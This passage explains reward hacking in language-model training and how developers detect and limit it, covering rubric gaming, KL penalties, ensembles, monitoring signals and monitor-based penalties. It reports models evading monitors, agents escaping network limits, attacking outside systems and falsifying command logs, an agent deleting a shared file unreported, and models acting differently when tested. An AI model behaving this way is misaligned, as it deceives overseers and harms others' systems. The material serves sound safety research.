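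A developer can instead change the comparisons, for example by balancing them by length. In *A Long Way to Go*, this worked better for technical answers than for dialogue. But balancing works only for features that someone thought to balance.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds artificial pairs instead. Some differ mainly in one quality that ought to matter, such as accuracy, and carry a label saying which response is better. Others carry a "tie" label to teach the reward model to ignore everything else. If the two scores differ by Δ, a standard loss for a tie is

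−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

This is lowest when Δ is 0, so any credit for a difference between the two responses raises the loss.

The paper makes ties mainly by taking two answers to one question and attaching them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so bullet points in one of them should not raise its score. But these ties don't cover bullet points in on-topic answers. Pairs with identical words and different formatting would test that directly. A few such pairs can create a preference for lists when the formatted version always wins, so a modest number labeled as ties might remove such a preference.

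### Scoring more features

A length penalty is the simplest term to add to a reward. *ODIN* tests a reward of r − αL, where L is the number of tokens and α is a constant. The penalty improved results at a given length, but less than the two-headed reward model did. It also penalizes a useful warning as much as filler of the same length. Format rewards have a similar weakness, since a response can satisfy them with empty tags.

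Feng and colleagues' system chooses a suitable check for each prompt instead of adding terms to one reward. In a test of choosing between reward models, it was 90.4% accurate, compared with 87.2% for the best single reward model. It also used about 80% fewer paid tokens in training than a GPT-5 judge. But chat has no exact check, and the Llama policy's chat score fell from 69.0 to 67.0.

For open-ended tasks, many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. An AI judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. This makes the reward easier to inspect than a single overall score, but the judge can misapply a criterion, and the rubric can omit something important.

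Mahmoud and colleagues separated these by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three frontier models then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. The panel also compared those responses with the untrained model's, without any rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
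| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality without a rubric, medical | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality without a rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

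The stronger judge made far fewer errors, but overall quality still fell. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics' design may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including things such as facts or disclaimers, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, each setting had a single run, and no human readers compared the final answers. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained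 with the strong judge kept improving, but that test also uses rubrics, with 76% of their weight on things to include.

Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This leaves the average direction of training about the same but adds noise, mostly to gains that depend on one criterion. Suppose one response leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the single criterion and 1.6 for the ten. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not an established mechanism.

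In a science experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, scores from a stronger judge late in training averaged 57.4% with half the criteria dropped and 50.4% without dropout. In the medical experiment, the gain was only 2 points. Quality still fell after its peak in both experiments, and in the science run without dropout, every late response reached the length limit. Dropping similar criteria together helped further. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes all three only one time in eight.

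Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguish current responses had the opposite effect. The stronger judge's medical score averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates the pressure on the criteria the policy is already learning to game.

Natural reward hacking usually exploits several of a judge's biases at once, which makes remedies hard to compare. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore plant known biases in a judge and track when the policy starts to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in a rubric before training.

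### Limiting optimisation

The simplest way to limit reward hacking is to stop training early. In Yang and colleagues' science experiment, the run without dropout peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout, so stopping at the right time would have helped more than the new reward design. The right time is hard to find, though, because the training reward kept rising. Yang and colleagues scored the policy every 20 steps with a judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

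In *ODIN*'s experiments, a larger KL penalty kept answers from growing too long, but those answers also won fewer comparisons. Lambert says in *Over Optimization* that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit in their experiments.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The policy can then produce responses with enormous reward errors so rarely that the penalty hardly changes, yet often enough to raise the average reward.

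Suppose that under the reference model, an error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the reference model, raises its average reward by about 20 points with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses gains the same 20 points with a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats. If the error is light-tailed, exceeding t with probability e^(−t), the same two policies gain only about 10 points each, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

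Almost all of the heavy-tailed policy's responses are ordinary, so its average quality can stay close to that of the reference model while its reward grows without limit. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit.

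Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing that would defeat a KL penalty. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13 nats and average reward by about 0.02 points. The later search for gibberish, on a different reward model, found text that scored about 26 points above GPT-5's answers, so the 2024 result may not hold for every reward model. Light tails also don't guarantee that a KL penalty will work when the reward model's errors depend on response quality. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

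Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the score r with the average of σ(r − r_ref) over several reference answers, where r_ref is a reference answer's score. This average is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the response to a reference answer. A 2-point lead over a reference answer gives 0.88 and a 26-point lead gives almost exactly 1, so the extra 24 points add only 0.12.

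The order of the scores stays the same, however, so gibberish that scored higher than a good answer still does. GRPO can also undo part of the benefit, because its scaling magnifies small differences between bounded scores. A bound that is too tight hides real differences. In *ODIN*'s experiments, clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 could hinder learning. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no reason to avoid very large losses if its reward were capped.

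### Combining several reward models

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, or combines them more cautiously, so that one model's mistake counts for less. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five separately pretrained language models. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

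Ensembles of five reward models did better than single reward models, and they worked best when each member was pretrained separately. Policies trained against the ensembles still produced summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for summary quality, because all the members made the same kind of mistake.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how quickly the benefit runs out. If each of J judges has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

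σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging five judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce it only to 60% and a hundred to 50.5%, which is slightly worse than the 50% achieved by two independent judges.

Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal errors they all share. Suppose all five give a padded answer 2 points more than a concise one. The padded answer may be 2 points better, or all five may overrate it by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them can distinguish the two. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as an exact check, or further assumptions.

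*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of n unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√n, but notes that mistakes the models share remain. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several AI evaluators made the reward curve smoother, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell.

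### Revising the reward during training

A fixed reward can help at first and do harm later, as in the post-ranking example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can avoid this by changing which attributes the reward counts. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in utility from a small increase, divided by the amount of shared resource the increase uses. In the example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so neglected attributes have the highest sensitivity.

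One version of their method rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes at each stage and holds the others fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16:

1. Reward the first and third attributes. They share 50 units of the resource, so the best split gives (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18.
2. Reward the second and fourth attributes. The state becomes (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20, which is the maximum.

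Each reward counts only two attributes, but in this example the rewards together lead the system to the optimum, which no fixed pair could do. Holding the unscored attributes fixed throughout left the system stuck at 16, and using these rewards together also avoids that problem.

The guarantee requires that utility have no increasing returns and that the resource cost of each additional unit of an attribute not fall as the attribute increases. The designer must know which attributes are most and least sensitive, including those that the current reward omits, and the system must not interfere with the updates. Without the restriction on unscored attributes, the designer must also review the system often enough, and the system must not waste resources. If the system might destroy a large amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to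 switch it off immediately.

One way to reduce blind spots in RLHF is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues recommended after their Pong experiment. If the policy has started to pad its answers, raters can compare padded answers with concise ones. The original data may have included few such comparisons.

*ODIN* points out that repeated labelling is expensive and works only if the raters' biases are controlled. New labels from people who like padding would reinforce it. *MetaRubric* (2026) automates part of the process by using the policy's errors to revise rubric criteria and their weights during training. Wang and colleagues warn that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

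### Patching a reward for padded answers

Suppose a grader for medical questions gives 1 point for each relevant claim, plus 0.5 points for every 100 tokens because it scores longer answers as more thorough. It does not check whether claims are true. After the policy starts padding its answers, the developers subtract 0.6 points per 100 tokens, which leaves a net penalty of 0.1. Later they also subtract 2 points for each false claim.

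| Response | Original reward | With length penalty | With length penalty and fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three true claims with an explanation, 200 tokens | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| The same, plus 600 tokens of filler | 7.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Three true claims and two false ones, 200 tokens | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Three true claims without an explanation, 100 tokens | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The length penalty moves the padded answer from first place to last, but the answer with two false claims now comes first. That answer had always scored 2 points more than the accurate answer of the same length, which mattered less while padding raised the score even more. Someone who checked only whether answers had become shorter would conclude that the patch had worked.

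The fact check removes the advantage of false claims, so the bare answer now scores highest. It beats the explained answer by only 0.1 points, but GRPO's scaling can magnify that gap. Training would then remove the explanations, which use tokens without raising the reward. Awarding a point for an explanation would help only if the grader could distinguish explanations from filler, which the original grader could not do.

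## Monitoring a training run

The reward rises both when the policy improves and when it exploits a fault in the grader, so a rising reward shows only that the optimiser is working. In the gold-score experiments, the proxy score kept rising after true quality had started to fall. The medical grader in the last example would have rewarded padding before its first patch and false claims afterwards. To tell real progress from reward hacking, developers need to track measurements that training does not optimise and read some of the policy's outputs.

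### Signals to watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Padding, or explanations that shrink to nothing | False content of ordinary length |
| Share of answers without an EOS token | Answers that never stop | Bad answers that finish on time |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Gibberish, strange spelling, some software faults | Loops, and faults the reference model already had |
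| Repetition | Loops and copied filler | Filler in varied words |
| Score from an independent grader | Gains that only the training grader credits | Mistakes that both graders make |

Average answer length can hide a small share of answers that never stop. Suppose 98% of answers have 400 tokens, and the other 2% run to the limit of 8,000. The average is 552 tokens, which could pass for a modest increase in detail, and the median is still 400. The share of answers without an EOS token shows the fault directly. If the code cuts answers before scoring them, developers should take these measurements on the uncut text, because cut answers all look as if they stopped in time.

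A sudden rise in KL divergence often means that the policy has started producing unusual text, such as the summaries without spaces. It can also indicate a bug. While reproducing OpenAI's 2019 code, Hugging Face ran an informal test without the step that adjusts the policy's probabilities for the sampling temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The KL divergence rose faster than expected, and performance got worse. The KL divergence is also worth computing separately for any unscored ending, where a rise suggests drift or a side effect of other training.

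Repeated phrases add little to the KL divergence, so counting repeated sequences is a better way to catch loops. An 800-token answer that repeats one 20-token sentence contains 797 overlapping four-token sequences, but only about 20 distinct ones. In ordinary prose, most of the 797 would be distinct.

An independent grader is one that is not used in training, such as a person, a more expensive judge or an exact check on hidden data. Random error in the training grader is enough to make the independent score rise less than the training score, but if the independent score falls while the training score rises, that is a reason to stop and investigate. The two graders need to make different mistakes, as do the judges in an ensemble.

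### The sign error of 2019

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 when a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy towards the text that raters liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and together the two changes kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

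Most of the signals in the table could have looked normal, because the continuations had a fixed length, the text was fluent, and the reward the optimiser received was rising. The reward model's original score, before the code reversed it, would have been falling, but only someone who plotted it separately would have known. Anyone who read a few continuations would have seen the fault at once. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater halt a training run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line.

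Reading samples catches common faults cheaply and rare ones poorly. If a fault appears in a share p of responses, the probability that n random samples include at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten sampled responses are 95% likely to include a fault that affects 26% of responses, but only 10% likely to include one that affects 1%. Reaching 95% for the rarer fault takes about 300 samples. Some of the samples should come from the highest-scoring responses, where exploits tend to be more common, and whoever reads the samples should check the whole output, including the parts the grader never receives.

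### Testing a grader for blind spots

Developers can find some blind spots before training starts. They take a set of ordinary responses, alter one part or property of each, and compare the scores before and after. If a change should affect the score but doesn't, the grader has a blind spot.

Suppose a developer tests a grader on 50 answers about medicines, each scored out of 10. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning typically moves its score up or down by about 0.3, so chance alone typically moves the average over the 50 answers by about 0.04.

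| Change to each answer | What the score should do | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it | Stay about the same | +0.01 |
| Delete the warning about side effects | Fall | −0.90 |
| Replace the last third with gibberish of the same length | Fall | 0 for every answer |
| Multiply the dose by ten | Fall | −0.03 |
| Add a paragraph that repeats the answer | Stay the same or fall | +0.60 |

The grader's score depends on whether the answer includes the warning. Gibberish in the last third changes the score by exactly zero on all 50 answers, which almost certainly means that the last third never reaches the grader, since different words would otherwise change the score slightly even if the grader did not penalize gibberish. The grader does receive the dose, but changing it moves the score by only −0.03, which is within the noise, so the grader does not penalize a potentially fatal error. It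 also rewards repetition. If the effects add up, an answer that drops its warning and repeats itself for two paragraphs gains 0.3 points.

An AI judge may score the same text differently each time, which would hide the exact zero. In that case, the developer can print the judge's input and check whether it contains the gibberish.

The test covers only the changes someone thinks to make. It also uses answers written before training, and the policy may later write text unlike any of them, so developers should repeat the test on fresh samples as training goes on.

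Researchers can test a monitor, a program or AI judge that flags bad behaviour, by training a model on a deliberately flawed reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a very small model to answer questions such as what colour a banana is. The reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and, as the deliberate flaw, added 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed".

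Adding "actually" to "A banana is yellow" raises the reward to 1.1 and triggers the monitor. Adding "indeed" raises the reward by the same amount without triggering it. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently, as one would have predicted from those two edits.

### When a violation pays

A penalty on flagged behaviour works only if the monitor catches enough of it. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 on average, and a violation earns 1 if the monitor misses it and −1 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a share q of violations, a violation earns on average

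(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−1) = 1 − 2q

This exceeds 0.6 whenever q is below 20%. At 10% detection a violation earns 0.8, and at 30% it earns 0.4.

The detection threshold is higher for hard tasks. If honest work earns a reward of only 0.1, violations earn more on average until detection reaches 45%. The threshold also applies separately to each kind of violation. A monitor that catches 90% of one kind and 10% of another may catch half of all violations, well above the 20% threshold. But the first kind earns −0.8 on average and the second earns 0.8, so training can replace the first with the second.

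*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that when violating a safety instruction earns more reward than following it, even after penalties, training can favour a policy that treats the instruction as an obstacle and ignores what it reveals about people's intentions. More training can then make the policy better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. A better monitor helps but does not remove the incentive. The argument is about what reward optimisation favours, and how far a particular training run goes in that direction is an empirical question.

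Concealment usually has a drawback for the system too. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) models a system that can work honestly, cheat openly, or cheat and hide it. A penalty can restore honest work on tasks the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, the penalty leads to hidden cheating if the system loses less by hiding than it would from the penalty, and still gains more from hidden cheating than from honest work. Hochberg finds that two alternatives do not always favour concealment: withdrawing the reward for cheating, and rewarding an honest report that a task cannot be solved. In the example above, hiding a violation that the monitor would otherwise catch gains 2 points. If the developers only withdrew the reward, so that a caught violation scored 0, hiding it would gain 1.

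Economists have long studied the same calculation for crime. If the penalty is large enough, checks can be rare. Scoring a caught violation at −9 instead of −1 would lower the threshold in the example from 20% to 4%. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) concludes that rare audits can deter AI agents if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agents can't learn in advance when an audit will happen. If agents can erase the evidence, developers have to make concealment harder or make violations less profitable, for example by giving credit for stopping.

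Gans and Holden apply this to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Many of the agents had already found the answers they were asked for, but by unauthorised means. They had read a published description of the benchmark that led them to expect a check on their methods, so they kept attacking other systems to find a way around it. OpenAI's grader did not check their methods. Some agents also developed ways to make a record of their commands show actions they had not taken.

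Larger penalties can also fail because of how GRPO scales rewards. *TAP* (2026) explains that once a penalty dominates the spread of scores in a group, making it larger barely changes the update, and has no effect on groups without a penalised response. Suppose a group has four honest responses that score 0.6 each and four violations, and the monitor catches 10% of violations. If a violation scores 1 when missed and −8 when caught, it averages 0.1, well below an honest response. But in 66% of such groups the monitor catches nothing, and GRPO gives each violation an advantage of +1 and each honest response −1. Over all groups, the average advantage of a violation is still +0.53, compared with +0.61 when a caught violation scores −1.

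*TAP*'s experiments support the same conclusion. With the negative rewards multiplied by 4 or 8, most risky episodes still ended in a violation, and the agent rarely checked before acting.

### Should a detector feed the reward?

Ward and colleagues tested a penalty for responses flagged by the monitor on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, using an arithmetic puzzle. The model returns a solution and the code that tests it, and earns full reward if the solution passes that test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, which the monitor always flags, or by leaving one of the puzzle's rules out of the test, which the monitor never flags. Before reinforcement learning, 2.0% of responses used a test that always passes and 1.6% left out a rule. After training with the penalty, no responses used a test that always passes, but about 26% left out a rule. Changing the size of the penalty made little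 difference. The monitor flagged no responses by the end of training, so a developer who relied on it could have concluded that the policy no longer cheated.

A detector can also start to miss behaviour it used to catch. In one experiment, *hacktrace* (2026) used a detector based on word frequencies to penalise cheating on programming problems. The detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random cheating solution as more suspicious than a random honest one, fell from 0.96 to 0.14, where chance is 0.5. It missed nearly all the cheating solutions, which now contained few comments. Another detector, which was not used in the reward, still flagged 96% of them.

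Other penalties in the same study kept working. A detector that combined several sets of code features stayed accurate for 240 training steps, with cheating at 1.2%. In a run with a larger model, 95.9% of passing solutions cheated under ordinary GRPO, compared with 4.0% under a penalty from a detector that read the model's internal states. So a penalty can work, at least for a while, if the detector is hard to evade. But the detector's own reports cannot show whether it is hard to evade.

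*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares penalties proportional to the monitor's score, fixed penalties for scores above a threshold, and discarding flagged responses. There was less reward hacking when the monitor had more influence on the reward (correlation −0.65). But models learned to evade monitors during training, so a monitor with enough influence to suppress hacking may also train the model to evade it.

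A detector that flags nothing during training is reassuring only if it still flags known violations, which developers can check by giving it labelled examples. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) ran 553 labelled responses through models before and after training. When training had used a detector directly as a penalty, that detector flagged none of the responses afterwards. This happened with all four detectors in all three repetitions. One of them could still distinguish hacking tokens from others almost perfectly, so its alarm threshold had failed even though the information was still there.

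Ward and colleagues found a way to use a monitor in training without adding it to the reward. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new weights to the model. Responses that the monitor flags update only one set, which the developers delete after training. Other responses update both sets. A response earns the same reward whether or not the monitor flags it, so the model earns no extra reward by evading the monitor. After the deletion, all kinds of cheating on the arithmetic puzzle fell to nearly zero, including the kind the monitor never flagged. On a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, the share of problems the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

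The approach in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, is promising, but Hu, Ward and colleagues note that they tested only small models and simple monitors. With the smallest model, they also needed a penalty on part of the training to maintain performance.

Whichever method they use, developers should keep at least one detector for measurement alone, preferably one that relies on different evidence from the detector in the reward. If both flag 40% of responses at first, but later the one in the reward flags none and the separate one still flags 25%, much of the cheating has probably changed form. Hochberg proposes a test based on such divergence, which requires assumptions about how accurate each detector is. Even the separate detector loses some independence if developers use it to choose which model to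 release. Picking the model with the lowest flagged rate out of 20 selects partly for evasion, though much more weakly than training against the detector would.

### How often the newest models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

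The table gives results for eight models as of early December 2026. The Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
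| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Anthropic's October post gives no comparable rates for released models, though it notes that their developers' own reports continue to describe reward hacking.

The large differences are informative because every model faced the same scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% is good evidence that it seldom cheats in these scenarios in ways Gray Swan can detect. Other tests can give quite different results. Gray Swan reports the same rate for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% and 30% on an unfinished benchmark.

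The measured cheating rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cheating that the test detects. If a model keeps cheating in 20% of runs while detection falls from 80% to 10%, the measured rate falls from 16% to 2%. A model may also behave differently in tests. In one environment, peralice added a line to the prompt saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 can also recognise a test without being told, its measured rates could be too low. peralice calls these results very tentative, since they took only a couple of days' work.

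The same post describes cases that first looked like false alarms. Fable 5.2 had said that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code, but the difference was large enough to matter. A grader that trusted the model's description would have judged the work honest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reports that exploits have become more complex and involve more steps. This could make them harder to detect even as simple cheating becomes rarer.

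A fall in cheating is more convincing when honest reporting also rises. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on programming tasks that they could pass in full only by breaking the rules. The overall cheating rate was 64.4%, but this is a poor guide to ordinary use because the tasks were designed to encourage cheating. Versions that cheated less still wrote correct code in almost all cases, and they more often told the user that a test contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5 did so in every report. Better concealment alone would not explain this, because these models disclosed the problem that others had exploited.

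Another approach tries to measure which goals a model has learned, rather than count violations. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and trained them on invented documents about what the model's grader likes and what someone else, such as the user, likes. They then tested which preferences the model followed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the shift towards the grader's preferences that the original study reported. This suggests that such training does not always make a model seek its grader's approval, but a model without that general tendency can still learn particular shortcuts.
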